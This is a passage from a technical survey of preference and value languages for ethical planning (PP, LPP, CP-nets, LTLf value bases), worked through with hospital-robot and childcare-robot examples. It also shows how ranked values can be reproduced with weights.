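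For general preferences, the weights match the language's ordering less closely. Son and Pontelli add the weights of a preference's two parts, whether they are joined by & or |. Under prompt | courteous, (ask, move) and (horn, move) therefore each score 1, so the program treats them as tied, although the language leaves them incomparable. A plan with the highest score is always non-dominated, but other non-dominated plans may score lower, and the program never returns those.

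A language by Delgrande, Schaub and Tompits, in *Domain-Specific Preferences for Causal Reasoning and Planning*, has two basic relations in place of these layers. A choice preference orders formulas by how much someone wants them to come true, and a temporal preference orders them by which should come true first. Someone planning an evening out might prefer Japanese food to French, and might also prefer to find a seat in the cinema before buying popcorn. For the robot, a temporal preference could put asking before the horn. Son and Pontelli translate such preferences into PP, and for the robot their translation would be:

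```
eventually(occ(ask) ∧ eventually(occ(horn))) ∧ until(¬occ(horn), occ(ask))
```

This formula requires both actions to occur. A robot that asks once and never needs the horn fails it, even though it did nothing in the wrong order.

### Alternatives with values

In *Planning with Qualitative Temporal Preferences* (2006), Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith revised PP into a language later named LPP. LPP keeps the formulas about histories and adds variables, so a designer can write "never sound the horn when there is any patient x nearby" once instead of once per patient. The formula then also covers patients the designer didn't know about.

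The larger change concerns ranking. In LPP, each alternative in a ranked list carries a value from an ordered scale, and lower values are closer to the ideal. The scale can run from 0 to 1, or it can be verbal, from *best* through *indifferent* to *worst*. A history gets the value of the first alternative it satisfies, or the worst value on the scale if it satisfies none. LPP also has a notation for conditions, a colon. For urgent deliveries, the robot's preference could be:

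```
rush = urgent : (prompt ∧ courteous)[0] ≫ prompt[0.2] ≫ courteous[0.7]
```

| Plan in the corridor | Prompt | Courteous | Value if urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (horn, move) | yes | no | 0.2 |
| (ask, move) | no | yes | 0.7 |
| (ask, horn, move) | no | no | 1 |

If the delivery isn't urgent, the condition fails and every plan gets 0, the best value. A second rule, *routine*, can cover those deliveries by putting *prompt* and *courteous* in the opposite order.

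The rule has to list "prompt and courteous" as a separate alternative because evaluation stops at the first match. In the dinner example, if pizza is listed first, a plan in which Claire eats both pizza and crêpes is no better than one in which she eats only pizza. With only prompt[0] ≫ courteous[0.7], a plan in which the robot is prompt and courteous would be no better than one in which it is prompt and rude. In PP's ranked lists, the later desire would still break the tie.

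In LPP, the value of Ψ₁ & Ψ₂ is the worse of the two values, and the value of Ψ₁ | Ψ₂ is the better. Bienvenu and colleagues find this more natural than PP's definitions, since fully satisfying one part of an "or" should be enough to satisfy the whole. The clumsy plan is still a problem under &, because each of the three plans in the corridor fails at least one of the two desires. Under prompt & courteous, all three therefore get the worst value and tie. Under prompt | courteous, only the clumsy plan gets the worst value.

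Other operators combine several preferences into a final ordering. *Lex* compares them in order of importance, and *sum* adds up the values. *Leximin* treats the preferences as equally important, sorts each plan's values from best to worst, and compares the sorted lists from the front. Bienvenu and colleagues score four of Claire's plans on two preferences, one about food and one about how long she has to wait. The last four columns show each plan's place under each operator.

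| Plan | Food | Time | lex (food first) | leximin | & | sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook crêpes at home | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4th | 4th | 2nd | 2nd= |
| Buy ingredients, cook spaghetti | 0 | 0.9 | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 4th |
| Eat spaghetti at a restaurant | 0 | 0.7 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 2nd= |
| Order a pizza | 0.4 | 0 | 3rd | 1st | 1st | 1st |

The crêpes, a fair compromise on both counts, come last under *leximin*, behind a plan that is perfect on food and terrible on time. In LPP, *leximin* compares the best values first, whereas in welfare economics the term means attending to the worst-off first. This matters for an ethical planner because a plan can make up for nearly failing one ethical value by fully satisfying another. & is the better choice for a designer who wants to guard against the worst failure.

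With these operators, the robot's whole preference is:

```
lex(safe, rush & routine)
```

Only one of the two conditional rules applies to any delivery and the other has the value 0, so & returns the value of the one that applies. LPP allows *lex* only on the outside of a formula, so a designer can't write "if urgent, lex(prompt, courteous)" and has to spell out the alternatives as above.

The 2011 version adds preferences about whole procedures, written as small programs. A hospital could describe its procedure for clearing a corridor (ask, wait, ask again, and only then sound the horn) and prefer plans in which the robot follows it. It could also require an apology some time after the procedure ends. Bienvenu and colleagues expect this to make preferences easier to obtain, because people often think in procedures.

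### How PPlan uses a preference to search

PPlan, the planner that Bienvenu and colleagues built for LPP, scores plans as it builds them, because generating every plan up to some length and then scoring them all quickly becomes unmanageable. PPlan starts from the initial state, adds one action at a time, and always extends the most promising partial plan.

After each action, PPlan rewrites the preference so that it covers only what remains to be settled, a technique called progression. The formula always(¬annoyed) stays the same as long as nobody is annoyed and becomes false when the horn sounds. A formula that requires an eventual apology becomes true when the robot apologises. PPlan can then discard the earlier states, because the rewritten formula contains all the information it needs from them.

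PPlan also calculates two values for every partial plan. The optimistic value assumes that everything still possible will turn out well, and the pessimistic value assumes that everything still unsettled will fail. Suppose the robot is in the corridor with an urgent delivery and uses the *rush* preference:

| Partial plan | Optimistic value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (move) | 0 | nothing has gone wrong yet |
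| (horn) | 0.2 | the robot can no longer be courteous |
| (ask) | 0.7 | the robot can no longer be prompt |

PPlan first tries (move), the most promising start, but the way is blocked. Driving at a blocked corridor delays nobody and annoys nobody in this model, so PPlan would go on to try (move, move), (move, move, move) and so on if plans had no length limit. At that limit, it turns to (horn) and extends it to (horn, move), which reaches the destination with a value of 0.2. Adding actions can never improve an optimistic value, so no plan that starts with (ask) can do better than 0.7, and PPlan can stop. The plan it returns is always a best one within the length limit.

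Bienvenu and colleagues tested PPlan on 60 versions of the dinner problem. In 55 of them, it examined fewer partial plans than two standard blind searches, often by a factor of ten. The comparison favoured the blind searches, which were given the best achievable value in advance and could stop as soon as they reached it. Some problems remained hard, including one where PPlan examined 16,878 partial plans. Adding common-sense rules, such as never driving twice in a row, cut this to 340. Most of the best plans had six actions or fewer, and PPlan was not meant to compete with the fastest planners.

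The optimistic value doesn't reflect progress, which is a weakness of the method. If the robot should eventually apologise to three people, a partial plan with two apologies scores no better than one with none, since all three apologies are still possible in both. Baier and McIlraith later added estimates of how far a plan is from satisfying such a formula.

### CP-nets

A CP-net (conditional preference network) is a set of statements that each compare the values of one variable, all else being equal. For example, "I prefer red wine to white if the meal includes meat" ranks two meals with meat that differ only in the wine, but it doesn't rank steak with white wine against fish with red.

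A CP-net for the robot could have two variables, the route it takes and the signal it gives when someone is in the way:

```
Route:   corridor ≻ theatre
Signal:  if corridor:  horn ≻ ask
         if theatre:   ask ≻ horn
```

One outcome is better than another if a chain of single changes, each for the worse, leads from the first to the second. Starting from the best outcome, such a chain runs through all four:

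(corridor, horn) ≻ (corridor, ask) ≻ (theatre, ask) ≻ (theatre, horn)

The best outcome is easy to find as long as no variable depends on itself through the others. One chooses the best route and then the best signal for that route.

The three statements in this example order every outcome, but other sets of statements can leave some outcomes unordered. Suppose the variables are promptness and courtesy, and the statements are "prompt is better than late" and "polite is better than rude". Then (prompt, rude) and (late, polite) are incomparable, because getting from one to the other takes one change for the worse and one for the better. A CP-net can't include a statement that promptness matters more than courtesy. An extension called TCP-nets adds such statements, and the planner PrefPlan uses them to compare final states.

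CP-nets describe outcomes at a single moment, with one value for each variable, so they can't express that the robot asked before it sounded the horn. A designer could add a variable for every fact at every step, but even with a limit of ten steps, the robot's six facts would need 66 variables. Comparisons made "all else being equal" would also rarely apply, because sounding the horn at step two instead of asking changes the later states as well, so two histories rarely differ in only one variable. The practical alternative is a variable that summarises the history, such as whether the robot asked first, but the rest of the system has to work out its value.

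In *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017) propose using such preference models for ethics. They argue that ethical principles, like preferences, put possible decisions in an order of priority, and that a machine needs a compact way to store that order. They match hard constraints to deontology, at least where its prohibitions can be written as forbidden combinations of variable values. They match weighted constraints to utilitarianism, and CP-nets to theories that rank options without measuring how much better one is than another.

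Conditional preference networks (CP-nets) seem to suit ethical preferences in two ways. They let a preference depend on circumstances, and people's reactions to trolley problems suggest that ethical judgements depend on context. They also need no numbers, which are cumbersome even for everyday preferences and perhaps more so for ethical ones. However, a CP-net can't represent every ordering, so it may only approximate the right one. Deciding which of two options is better can also take a great deal of computation, which would be a serious problem for a machine that has to choose quickly between two disastrous outcomes.

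Loreggia and colleagues also suggest measuring how far someone's preferences are from a "moral CP-net" that serves as a standard. The idea comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who held that morality requires ranking preferences themselves. But a small change to a network can change the ordering of outcomes a lot. In the robot's network, reversing the statement about the route reverses the order of four of the six pairs of outcomes. Reversing the statement about the signal in the corridor reverses one pair and makes another incomparable. Both changes affect only one line, so counting changed lines would be a poor measure of moral distance.

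If the moral standard is uncertain, they suggest using a probabilistic version of CP-nets that Rossi and Venable developed with Nicholas Mattei and others. It assigns probabilities to different orderings, and learning what is moral would mean shifting those probabilities until one ordering is certain. All of this is a research proposal, without an implementation or experiment.

### The case against utilities, and the numbers that remain

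The designers of these languages give similar reasons for not using numeric utilities. Son and Pontelli want users to describe what they prefer without having to work out how to encode it, which they believe utility functions require. Bienvenu and colleagues argue that numeric preferences are hard to obtain from people. In 2006 they added that the utilities common in decision-theoretic planning depend only on the current state, whereas many preferences concern how a plan unfolds over time. This is a fair objection to state-based utilities but not to numbers in general, since PDDL3 attaches numeric penalties to conditions on whole histories. The claims about ease of use are plausible but untested, and Bienvenu and colleagues say they did no usability study.

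LPP also contains values, and its inventors added them on purpose. They found that PP's purely ordinal rankings left too many plans incomparable and offered few natural ways to combine preferences. With values from one ordered scale, any two plans are comparable. The price is that someone has to supply the values, and with *sum* a designer can even write the robot's PDDL3 metric in LPP, with every penalty divided by ten:

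```
sum(prompt[0] ≫ ¬prompt[0.3], courteous[0] ≫ ¬courteous[0.2], safe[0] ≫ ¬safe[1])
```

A preference language differs from a set of ranks or weights in degree, and how much it differs depends largely on the operators the designer uses. If the value of Claire's crêpes on food rises from 0.5 to 0.6, only the ordering under *sum* changes, because the crêpes no longer tie with the restaurant. If it rises to 0.8, the ordering under & changes too, because the crêpes' worst value is now worse than the restaurant's 0.7 for time. That comparison makes sense only if 0.8 for food and 0.7 for time are on the same scale. Neither change affects the ordering under *lex*, which never compares a value for food with a value for time.

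## How does a language of ranked temporal values work?

In LPP, a designer can choose among many operators, and the choice can reverse the order of two plans. The framework by Grandi and colleagues leaves far fewer choices. The designer writes each value as a formula about a plan's history and assigns it to a level of importance, and the planner compares plans one level at a time. Grandi and colleagues use no weights because they wanted to guarantee that many minor values, such as politeness, could never override a major one, such as safety.

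### Values as formulas

The formulas are written in LTLf, linear temporal logic over finite histories. An LTLf formula is true or false at each point in a history, and a plan satisfies a value if the value's formula is true at the start of the plan's history. In the table, p stands for any fact, and φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

| Formula | Plain reading | True at a given point if |
|---|---|---|
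| p | p holds now | the current state contains p |
| ¬φ | not φ | φ is false |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ | both are true |
| Xφ | next φ | there is a next state, and φ is true there |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every point before that |
| Fφ | eventually φ | φ is true now or at some later point |
| Gφ | always φ | φ is true now and at every later point |
| do(i, a) | agent i does a | the next action of agent i is a |

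Fφ is short for true U φ, and Gφ is short for ¬F¬φ. The formula do(i, a) appears only in the 2023 version of the framework, which covers several agents.

Many values need only one temporal operator. "Never harm a human" becomes G¬harmed, and "walk the dog at some point" becomes F walked. Since G applies to every state, G¬annoyed is false even if the robot annoys someone who then calms down, so the hospital robot's model no longer has to keep *annoyed* true forever.

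Operators can also be nested. One of Grandi and colleagues' examples is a rule to close external doors immediately after opening them if the weather is cold. A designer could write it as follows, with an arrow for "if … then":

```
G((cold ∧ open) → X¬open)
```

X¬open requires a next state in which the door is closed, so a robot that ends its plan with the door open in cold weather breaks the rule. If the designer wrote the similar-looking ¬X open instead, the robot could open the door as its final action and still satisfy the rule, because ¬X open is true in the last state of a history, which has no next state.

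Another useful combination is FGφ, which means that φ is true from some point onward. In a finite history, this is equivalent to φ being true in the final state.

### When no plan satisfies every value

Whether an agent faces a moral conflict, in which no plan of any length satisfies all of its values, can depend on the initial state. For example, the hospital robot has to choose between a delay and annoyance only if someone is blocking the corridor.

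Other conflicts arise in every initial state. Asking always delays this robot, so "ask at some point" and "never be delayed" always conflict. Grandi and colleagues call such a conflict physical, because the description of the actions acts as the robot's laws of nature. A different robot that could call ahead without stopping might satisfy both values. "Always keep the door open" and "close the door at some point" conflict for any robot in any world, so that conflict is logical and can be resolved only by changing the values.

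An agent in a moral conflict has to set some values aside until a plan can satisfy the rest. The remaining set is called a contraction. Every plan produces one, consisting of the values it satisfies, so the agent needs a definition of which contractions are best. Keeping as many values as possible doesn't settle the choice between killing someone and leaving a door open. Grandi and colleagues adopt the philosopher Isaac Levi's idea that some values only break ties when more important ones leave the choice open.

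A value base is a list of sets of formulas (Ω₁, Ω₂, …, Ωₘ) that records which values are the tie-breakers. The most important values are in Ω₁. Unlike PP's ranked lists, a value base doesn't require values in the same set to be ranked against one another.

### Comparing plans level by level

To compare plans A and B qualitatively, the planner looks for the first level at which they satisfy different values. B is better if, at that level, it satisfies every value that A satisfies and at least one more. If each plan satisfies a value that the other doesn't, the plans are incomparable. If they satisfy the same values at every level, they are equally good.

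In symbols, let Sat(Ωₖ, A) be the set of values at level k that plan A satisfies. B is strictly better than A if, for some level k:

Sat(Ωₖ, A) ⊂ Sat(Ωₖ, B), and Sat(Ωⱼ, A) = Sat(Ωⱼ, B) for every j < k

The quantitative comparison counts the values in each set instead of comparing the sets themselves. B is better if it satisfies more values at the first level where the counts differ. This makes any two plans comparable.

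Suppose the hospital robot's value base has safety at level 1, and promptness and courtesy together at level 2. In a blocked corridor far from the theatre, its plans satisfy these values:

| Plan | G¬dangerous (level 1) | G¬delayed (level 2) | G¬annoyed (level 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ask, move) | yes | no | yes |
| (horn, move) | yes | yes | no |
| (ask, horn, move) | yes | no | no |

Both methods rank the clumsy third plan last, unlike PP's & operator. The plans (ask, move) and (horn, move) are incomparable under the qualitative comparison and tied under the quantitative one.

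This matters more if there is a third level containing a value that only (ask, move) satisfies, such as saving compressed air. Under the quantitative comparison, the plans tie at level 2, so the planner compares them at level 3 and prefers (ask, move). Under the qualitative comparison, the planner never reaches level 3, so the plans stay incomparable however many lower-level values only (ask, move) satisfies.

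Counting also has a weakness, because the result depends on how the designer divides up the values. The formula F(destination ∧ ¬delayed), "arrive without a delay", is hardly a separate value from G¬delayed. But if the designer adds it to level 2, (horn, move) satisfies two values there and (ask, move) satisfies only one, so the robot sounds the horn. The two plans remain incomparable under the qualitative comparison.

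### The blood delivery and the morality level

In Grandi and colleagues' version of the hospital example, the robot has desires as well as values. Its values are never to do anything dangerous (level 1) and never to annoy anyone (level 2). Its desires are to reach the destination and to reach it without a delay. In the PDDL3 version, reaching the destination was a hard goal instead.

| Formula | (ask, move) | (horn, move) far from the theatre | (horn, move) near the theatre |
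|---|---|---|---|
| G¬dangerous | yes | yes | no |
| G¬annoyed | yes | no | no |
| F destination | yes | yes | yes |
| F(destination ∧ ¬delayed) | no | yes | yes |

The last formula works only because *delayed* stays true once it becomes true. If *delayed* could become false again, a late robot could satisfy the desire by arriving after that.

The robot's morality level, written μ, is the rank of its desires among its values. The designer inserts all the desires at level μ and moves any values at or below that level down by one. With two levels of values, μ can be 1, 2 or 3, and a higher μ gives more values priority over the desires.

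| Morality level | Order of importance | Far from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | not dangerous, not annoying, desires | ask | ask |
| 2 | not dangerous, desires, not annoying | horn | ask |
| 1 | desires, not dangerous, not annoying | horn | horn |

At morality level 3 and far from the theatre, both plans are safe, so the planner next compares them on annoyance. Only (ask, move) avoids it, so the robot asks, and the planner never considers the delay. At morality level 2, the planner considers the desires before annoyance. Both plans reach the destination, but only (horn, move) avoids a delay, so the robot sounds the horn. Grandi and colleagues suggest level 2 for an urgent delivery to an ongoing surgery.

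Sounding the horn near the operating theatre fails the safety value. As long as that value comes first, no urgency can make up for the failure, so the robot asks instead at morality levels 2 and 3. At level 1, it would sound the horn there to save time, so Grandi and colleagues recommend restricting this robot to levels 2 and 3.

In PP and LPP, the designer could make the robot adapt to urgent deliveries by writing a condition into the preference. Here, someone changes one number without changing the formulas. Grandi and colleagues call the morality level possibly the most significant feature of their model because it lets a robot handle goals of very different urgency.

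However, it moves all the desires together, which can produce behavior that few hospitals would want. Suppose the person in the corridor ignores the robot's request. At morality level 3, never annoying anyone is more important than arriving at all, so the robot would leave the blood undelivered rather than sound the horn, even in an ordinary corridor. A designer could fix this by making arrival a separate value, ranked between safety and courtesy, and leaving only punctuality among the desires. The robot would then sound the horn if nothing else worked, and the morality level would determine only whether it also did so to save time.

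The comparison also makes it easy to explain why one plan is better than another without presenting a sum, because a single value or set of values always decides between them. If the surgeon asks why the robot didn't use its horn, the answer is that the robot was near the theatre, where the horn would have been dangerous. Explaining why a plan is better than all the alternatives is harder, as Grandi and colleagues acknowledge, since different values may have ruled out different alternatives.

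### Equal shares and other people's toys

In 2023, Grandi and colleagues added agents and actions to the formulas. As in PP, a designer can now prohibit the horn near the theatre directly, with G¬(theatre ∧ do(robot, horn)). In their main example, the childcare robot, Rob, looks after two children, Adam and Beth. Any of the three can try to move a toy from one person to another. The attempt succeeds if the toy is where the agent expects it and nobody else tries to move it at the same time.

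The value base has three levels:

1. Subsistence: Adam ends up with at least one toy, and so does Beth. These are two separate formulas, each beginning with FG.
2. Property: nobody takes a toy from someone else, although people may give away their own.
3. Equality: both children end up with the same number of toys.

Equality concerns an outcome. Its formula says that, for some number n, each child has at least n toys but not n + 1, and the operators FG in front apply this to the final state. Property is a prohibition on acts, and its formula has the form

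```
G¬do(i, Move(j, l, A))
```

for every toy A and all agents i, j and l such that j is neither i nor l. In words, agent i never moves a toy from another agent j to anyone else. The formula mentions only the action, so even an unsuccessful grab violates it. A consequentialist value and a deontological one can therefore stand in the same list, and the planner compares plans on both in the same way.

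If Rob starts with two toys, he can give one to each child and satisfy everything. If he has only one, the values conflict:

| Plan | Adam has a toy | Beth has a toy | Nobody takes a toy | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rob keeps the toy | no | no | yes | yes |
| Rob gives it to Adam | yes | no | yes | no |
| Rob gives it to Beth | no | yes | yes | no |

When subsistence ranks first, giving the toy to either child is better than keeping it. The framework doesn't determine which child should get it, because the two gifts are incomparable under the qualitative comparison and tied under the quantitative one. If the designer swaps the ranks of subsistence and equality without changing the formulas, Rob's best plan is to keep the toy, because he then satisfies equality and property, and the children's lack of toys matters only at the lowest level.

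The order also determines when Rob may break the rule about property. Suppose Adam has two toys, Beth has none, and neither child will move. With the original order, Rob should give one of Adam's toys to Beth, because subsistence outranks property. But if Adam has three toys and Beth has one, both children have enough for subsistence, and Rob should leave the toys where they are, because equality ranks below property.

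A small change to a formula can remove the conflict. Grandi and colleagues define subsistence by the final state alone, so a child who has played with the toy and passed it on counts as having nothing. Replacing FG with F would require each child to have a toy only at some point. Rob could then give the single toy to Adam, who passes it to Beth, who gives it back to Rob. Both children have had a toy, nobody has taken one, and the children end up equal, with none each. The choice between F and FG is therefore an ethical judgement about whether taking turns is good enough.

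### Planning around other agents

The comparison of Rob's plans so far assumes that the planner knows what the children will do. This is reasonable if a central planner directs everyone, but children rarely cooperate that much. If Rob doesn't know what Adam and Beth will do, each of his plans could lead to many different histories.

Rob can compare plans by the best history each could produce or by the worst. Either method can leave him without guidance. If he starts with all the toys, Adam could block every move he makes while Beth moves toys around in a way that violates as many values as possible, so every plan has the same worst case. Comparing best cases does rule out taking toys, because a plan in which Rob takes one violates property even if the children behave perfectly.

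But judging actions by their best case can encourage laziness. In another of Grandi and colleagues' examples, several agents share the value that someone should empty a bin. An agent's best case is as good if it does nothing as if it empties the bin, because another agent might empty it.

They therefore propose considering anticipated blame, which can be active or passive. An agent is actively blameworthy if its plan guarantees that a value will fail whatever the others do, although the agents could together have satisfied the value. It is passively blameworthy if the others might act so that the value fails under this plan but would have held if the agent had chosen differently. The agent that leaves the bin alone risks passive blame because the others might leave it too, and it can remove that risk by emptying the bin.

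Blame can also distinguish plans when comparing their worst cases does not. If Rob takes a toy, he is to blame for violating property. If he doesn't, Beth may still take one, but Rob is not to blame for that. Grandi and colleagues use these examples to show how blame can separate plans, but they don't define a full ordering based on it.

*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) extended the idea to agents that are also unsure of the initial state. It added contributive responsibility for cases such as three people pushing a car off a cliff when two would be enough. No one person guarantees the result or could prevent it by stopping alone, so neither active nor passive responsibility applies. Each person is still contributively responsible, as a necessary member of some pair whose pushing was sufficient.

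Parker and colleagues also prove that agents can coordinate without communicating. If every agent follows a plan that carries no risk of passive responsibility for a bad outcome, the outcome won't occur unless it was inevitable. However, such plans may be unattractive. In their example, an autonomous car approaches a junction without knowing whether another car has already crossed. Any plan in which it moves could lead to a collision that waiting would have prevented. The car can avoid all risk of blame for a collision only by never crossing, but then it is actively responsible for failing to reach the other side. Choosing between these failures requires comparing blame across several values, which Parker and colleagues leave to future work.

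### Admitted limits and later work

Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is less suited to values that people satisfy by degree, such as punctuality. PDDL3's soft goals have the same limitation. Repetition is a related problem. Once the robot has annoyed someone, G¬annoyed gives it no reason not to annoy ten more people. The system by Dennis and others keeps track of repeated violations, as Grandi and colleagues point out, but it can't express temporal values. A designer can get part of the way with extra formulas such as

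```
¬F(do(robot, ask) ∧ XF do(robot, ask))
```

which means that the robot never asks more than once. Each further threshold needs another formula.

The framework also assumes that every action has one predictable result, and the multi-agent version assumes that all agents share one value base. It does not specify where the values come from, and Grandi and colleagues had not yet tested it on a robot. *Ethical Planning with Multiple Temporal Values* (Parker, Grandi and colleagues, 2022) discusses the model's philosophical implications. Parker also wrote a thesis at the University of Toulouse, *Ethical evaluation in multi-agent systems* (2024).

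In *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf*, De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2025) relax the assumption that an agent follows a fixed sequence of actions. They consider strategies, in which the agent chooses each action based on what has happened so far. They observe that there is rarely a strategy that does at least as well as every other in all circumstances, so an agent often can't avoid the risk of passive responsibility, even when it tries to minimise its blame.

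Their solution is a stricter notion, strong passive responsibility. It applies only if another strategy would have prevented the bad outcome and done at least as well in every other circumstance. Suppose an agent should make sure that a plant gets water exactly once, and it might rain. If the agent never waters the plant and the weather stays dry, it could have prevented the failure, but it has an excuse because watering could have been a mistake if it had rained. An agent that waters both day and night has no excuse, since that strategy fails in any weather, while doing nothing succeeds if it rains exactly once. De Giacomo and colleagues show that an agent can always find a strategy that avoids strong passive responsibility for a given outcome.

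## Which orderings of plans can each approach state?

Unlike a PDDL3 metric, value bases can use temporal formulas of any complexity as values, which determines what a designer can say about a single plan. They also compare plans by rank instead of adding up penalties, a separate choice that determines how those statements combine into an ordering of plans.

### Weights on temporal formulas

A designer can combine LTLf with weights as easily as with ranks. Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, give each formula in a list a value greater than 0 and at most 1. The value of a history h is the sum over the formulas it satisfies:

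V(h) = Σ V(φ), for every formula φ that is true of h

The rule about closing the door immediately after opening it in cold weather needs nested temporal operators, which PDDL3 doesn't allow. That counts in favour of LTLf, but not in favour of ranks, because the same formula can carry a value of 0.2. The approaches described so far fill all four combinations:

| | Added up | Compared by priority |
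|---|---|---|
| Facts in the final state | the utilities of Lindner and colleagues | TCP-nets in PrefPlan |
| LTLf formulas about the history | Cao and colleagues | the value bases of Grandi and colleagues |

Cao and colleagues study an agent that needs a strategy that works however its surroundings behave. In that setting, unlike in classical planning, "the sum over the satisfied formulas" has two meanings. In their example, a robot's goals are to visit five rooms of equal value. One path always leads to Room 1. The other leads to either Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5, and the robot can't control which. If only visits that the robot can guarantee in advance count, the first path scores one room and the second scores none. If the rooms it actually visits count, the second path scores two in every case. A classical plan has only one history, so the two sums are always equal.

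Some known limits of numeric rewards also come more from the features the rewards depend on than from adding the rewards up. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that no Markov reward, meaning a number that depends only on the present state and action, can express certain partial orderings of histories. Such a reward can't make the penalty for the horn depend on whether the robot asked first, unless the state records that it asked. A weight on an LTLf formula can, because the formula is about the whole history.

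### The whole ordering or only the best plan

A formalism can state an ordering in a weak sense, by putting the right plan first, or in a strong sense, by putting all the plans in the right order, including the bad ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require the strong sense, both because the weak one is nearly trivial to satisfy and because a program in a complex environment often can't find the best plan and has to choose correctly among worse ones. The weak sense is nearly trivial because, for almost any behaviour, some reward function favours it.

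The same reason applies to ethical planning. Grandi and colleagues say that in practice it may often be impossible to guarantee a non-dominated plan, and they suggest looking for algorithms that come close. A planner that can't find a non-dominated plan must be able to identify the next best one, so the stronger sense is the right one here.

### Weights that reproduce ranks

Weights can reproduce a value base exactly, provided that it has finitely many values and uses the quantitative comparison, which counts the satisfied values at each level. The designer sets the weights from the bottom up:

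1. Every value at the lowest level gets the weight 1.
2. Every value at the next level up gets a weight of 1 plus the sum of all the weights below that level.
3. The designer repeats the second step until every level has weights.

To see why this works, suppose plan A is better than plan B under the quantitative comparison. Let k be the first level at which they satisfy different numbers of values, and let w be the weight of each value at that level.

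- Above level k, both plans satisfy equally many values at each level, so these levels add the same amount to both totals.
- At level k, A satisfies at least one more value than B, so it gains a lead of at least w.
- Below level k, B can catch up by no more than the sum of all the weights there, which is w − 1.

A's total is therefore higher by at least 1. If the counts are the same at every level, the totals are equal. So the weights order every pair of plans the same way the ranks do.

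At morality level 3, the hospital robot's two desires are at the bottom and get 1 each. The value of never annoying anyone gets 1 + 2 = 3, and the value of never doing anything dangerous gets 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. Asking satisfies both values and the desire to arrive, for a total of 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. Far from the theatre, the horn satisfies the safety value and both desires, for a total of 6 + 1 + 1 = 8. The other morality levels need different weights for the same formulas:

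| Morality level | Not dangerous | Not annoying | Each desire | (ask, move) | (horn, move), far from the theatre | (horn, move), near the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 8 |

In all six cases, the plan with the highest total also ranks first under the value base. The same construction gives Son and Pontelli's weights of 4, 2 and 1 when each level has only one value.

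Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2021), in *On the dominant set selection problem and its application to value alignment*, proved an equivalent result for choosing sets of norms. In their example, a country considers four norms for its airports. Letting people cross the border freely and banning baggage scans promote freedom of movement, while requiring passports and requiring baggage scans promote safety. The country can't require passports while letting everyone cross freely, or require scans while banning them. If freedom of movement ranks above safety, the method gives the first two norms a weight of 3 and the other two a weight of 1. The best permitted set is then free crossing and no scans, which totals 6. If the two values rank equally, all four norms have a weight of 1, and four permitted pairs tie at 2.

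The ratios between such weights have no meaning of their own. The 6 and the 3 at morality level 3 don't mean that danger is twice as bad as annoyance, and 600 and 30 would produce the same ordering. Smaller weights sometimes work too. If arrival were a hard goal, every plan would satisfy it, and a weight of 2 for courtesy would outweigh punctuality.

Steep weights can guarantee that minor values never override a major one, as Grandi and colleagues wanted, but only for a fixed list of values. If someone adds a third desire with a weight of 1 to the robot's list at morality level 3, the three desires together weigh as much as courtesy, and a rude plan can tie with a polite one. The designer then has to recalculate the weights above the new desire, whereas with a value base they only have to add a formula.

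### Incomparable plans and sets of weightings

No single weighting can reproduce the qualitative comparison, because giving each plan a single total never leaves two plans incomparable. The solution is to use several weightings and require them to agree. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021), written with normative questions particularly in mind, defines this agreement for utility functions in general. Plan A is at least as good as plan B if and only if every function in the set gives A at least as high a value as B.

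For a robot with safety at level 1 and both promptness and courtesy at level 2, two weightings are enough. Both give safety a weight of 4. The first gives promptness 2 and courtesy 1, and the second swaps those two weights.

| Plan in the corridor | Promptness counts more | Courtesy counts more |
|---|---|---|
| (ask, move) | 5 | 6 |
| (horn, move) | 6 | 5 |
| (ask, horn, move) | 4 | 4 |

The weightings disagree about the first two plans, which are therefore incomparable. They agree that the third plan is worse than both.

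Averaging the weightings would give promptness and courtesy a weight of 1.5 each, so the first two plans would tie instead of being incomparable.

The method works for any value base under the qualitative comparison. Each weighting must rank the values within every level in a strict order and make each value outweigh all lower values combined. Each value must also come first within its level in at least one weighting. Then, if one plan satisfies every value at the deciding level that another plan does, plus at least one more, all the weightings favour it. If each plan satisfies a value at that level that the other doesn't, at least one weighting favours the first plan and at least one favours the second. The method never needs more weightings than there are values in the largest level.

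*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets an incomplete preference as the comparisons shared by every member of a family of complete preferences. It mentions economic examples in which the decision maker is made up of several agents. In a hospital, the two weightings might belong to a surgeon and a nurse, and the robot's ordering would then contain only the judgements they share.

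Sets of functions can express every ordering of plans, complete or not, a result that *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) credits to Evren and Ok. One such set contains, for each plan P, a function that gives 1 to every plan at least as good as P and 0 to all others. But this can require as many functions as there are plans, and the functions need not be related to weights on ethical features.

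Preference languages can also state directly that two outcomes are incomparable. *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) gives two reasons for allowing this. Asking someone to compare every pair of outcomes may be impractical, and some outcomes, such as sacrificing passengers or pedestrians, may not be comparable. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot should preferably visit either region B or region E rather than region A, but nothing is known about how B compares with E.

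Their method compares histories by the most preferred goals each achieves. Oddly, this makes visiting both B and E incomparable with visiting B alone, because neither B nor E is preferred to B. A value base with B and E at the same level would rank visiting both higher. The goals are the same temporal formulas in both methods, so the difference comes only from how each method combines them.

### Violations without a limit

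Steep weights can be constructed only if the total from the lower levels is limited. True-or-false values limit it because a plan can violate each value only once. The system by Dennis and others keeps track of repeated violations, so it has no such limit.

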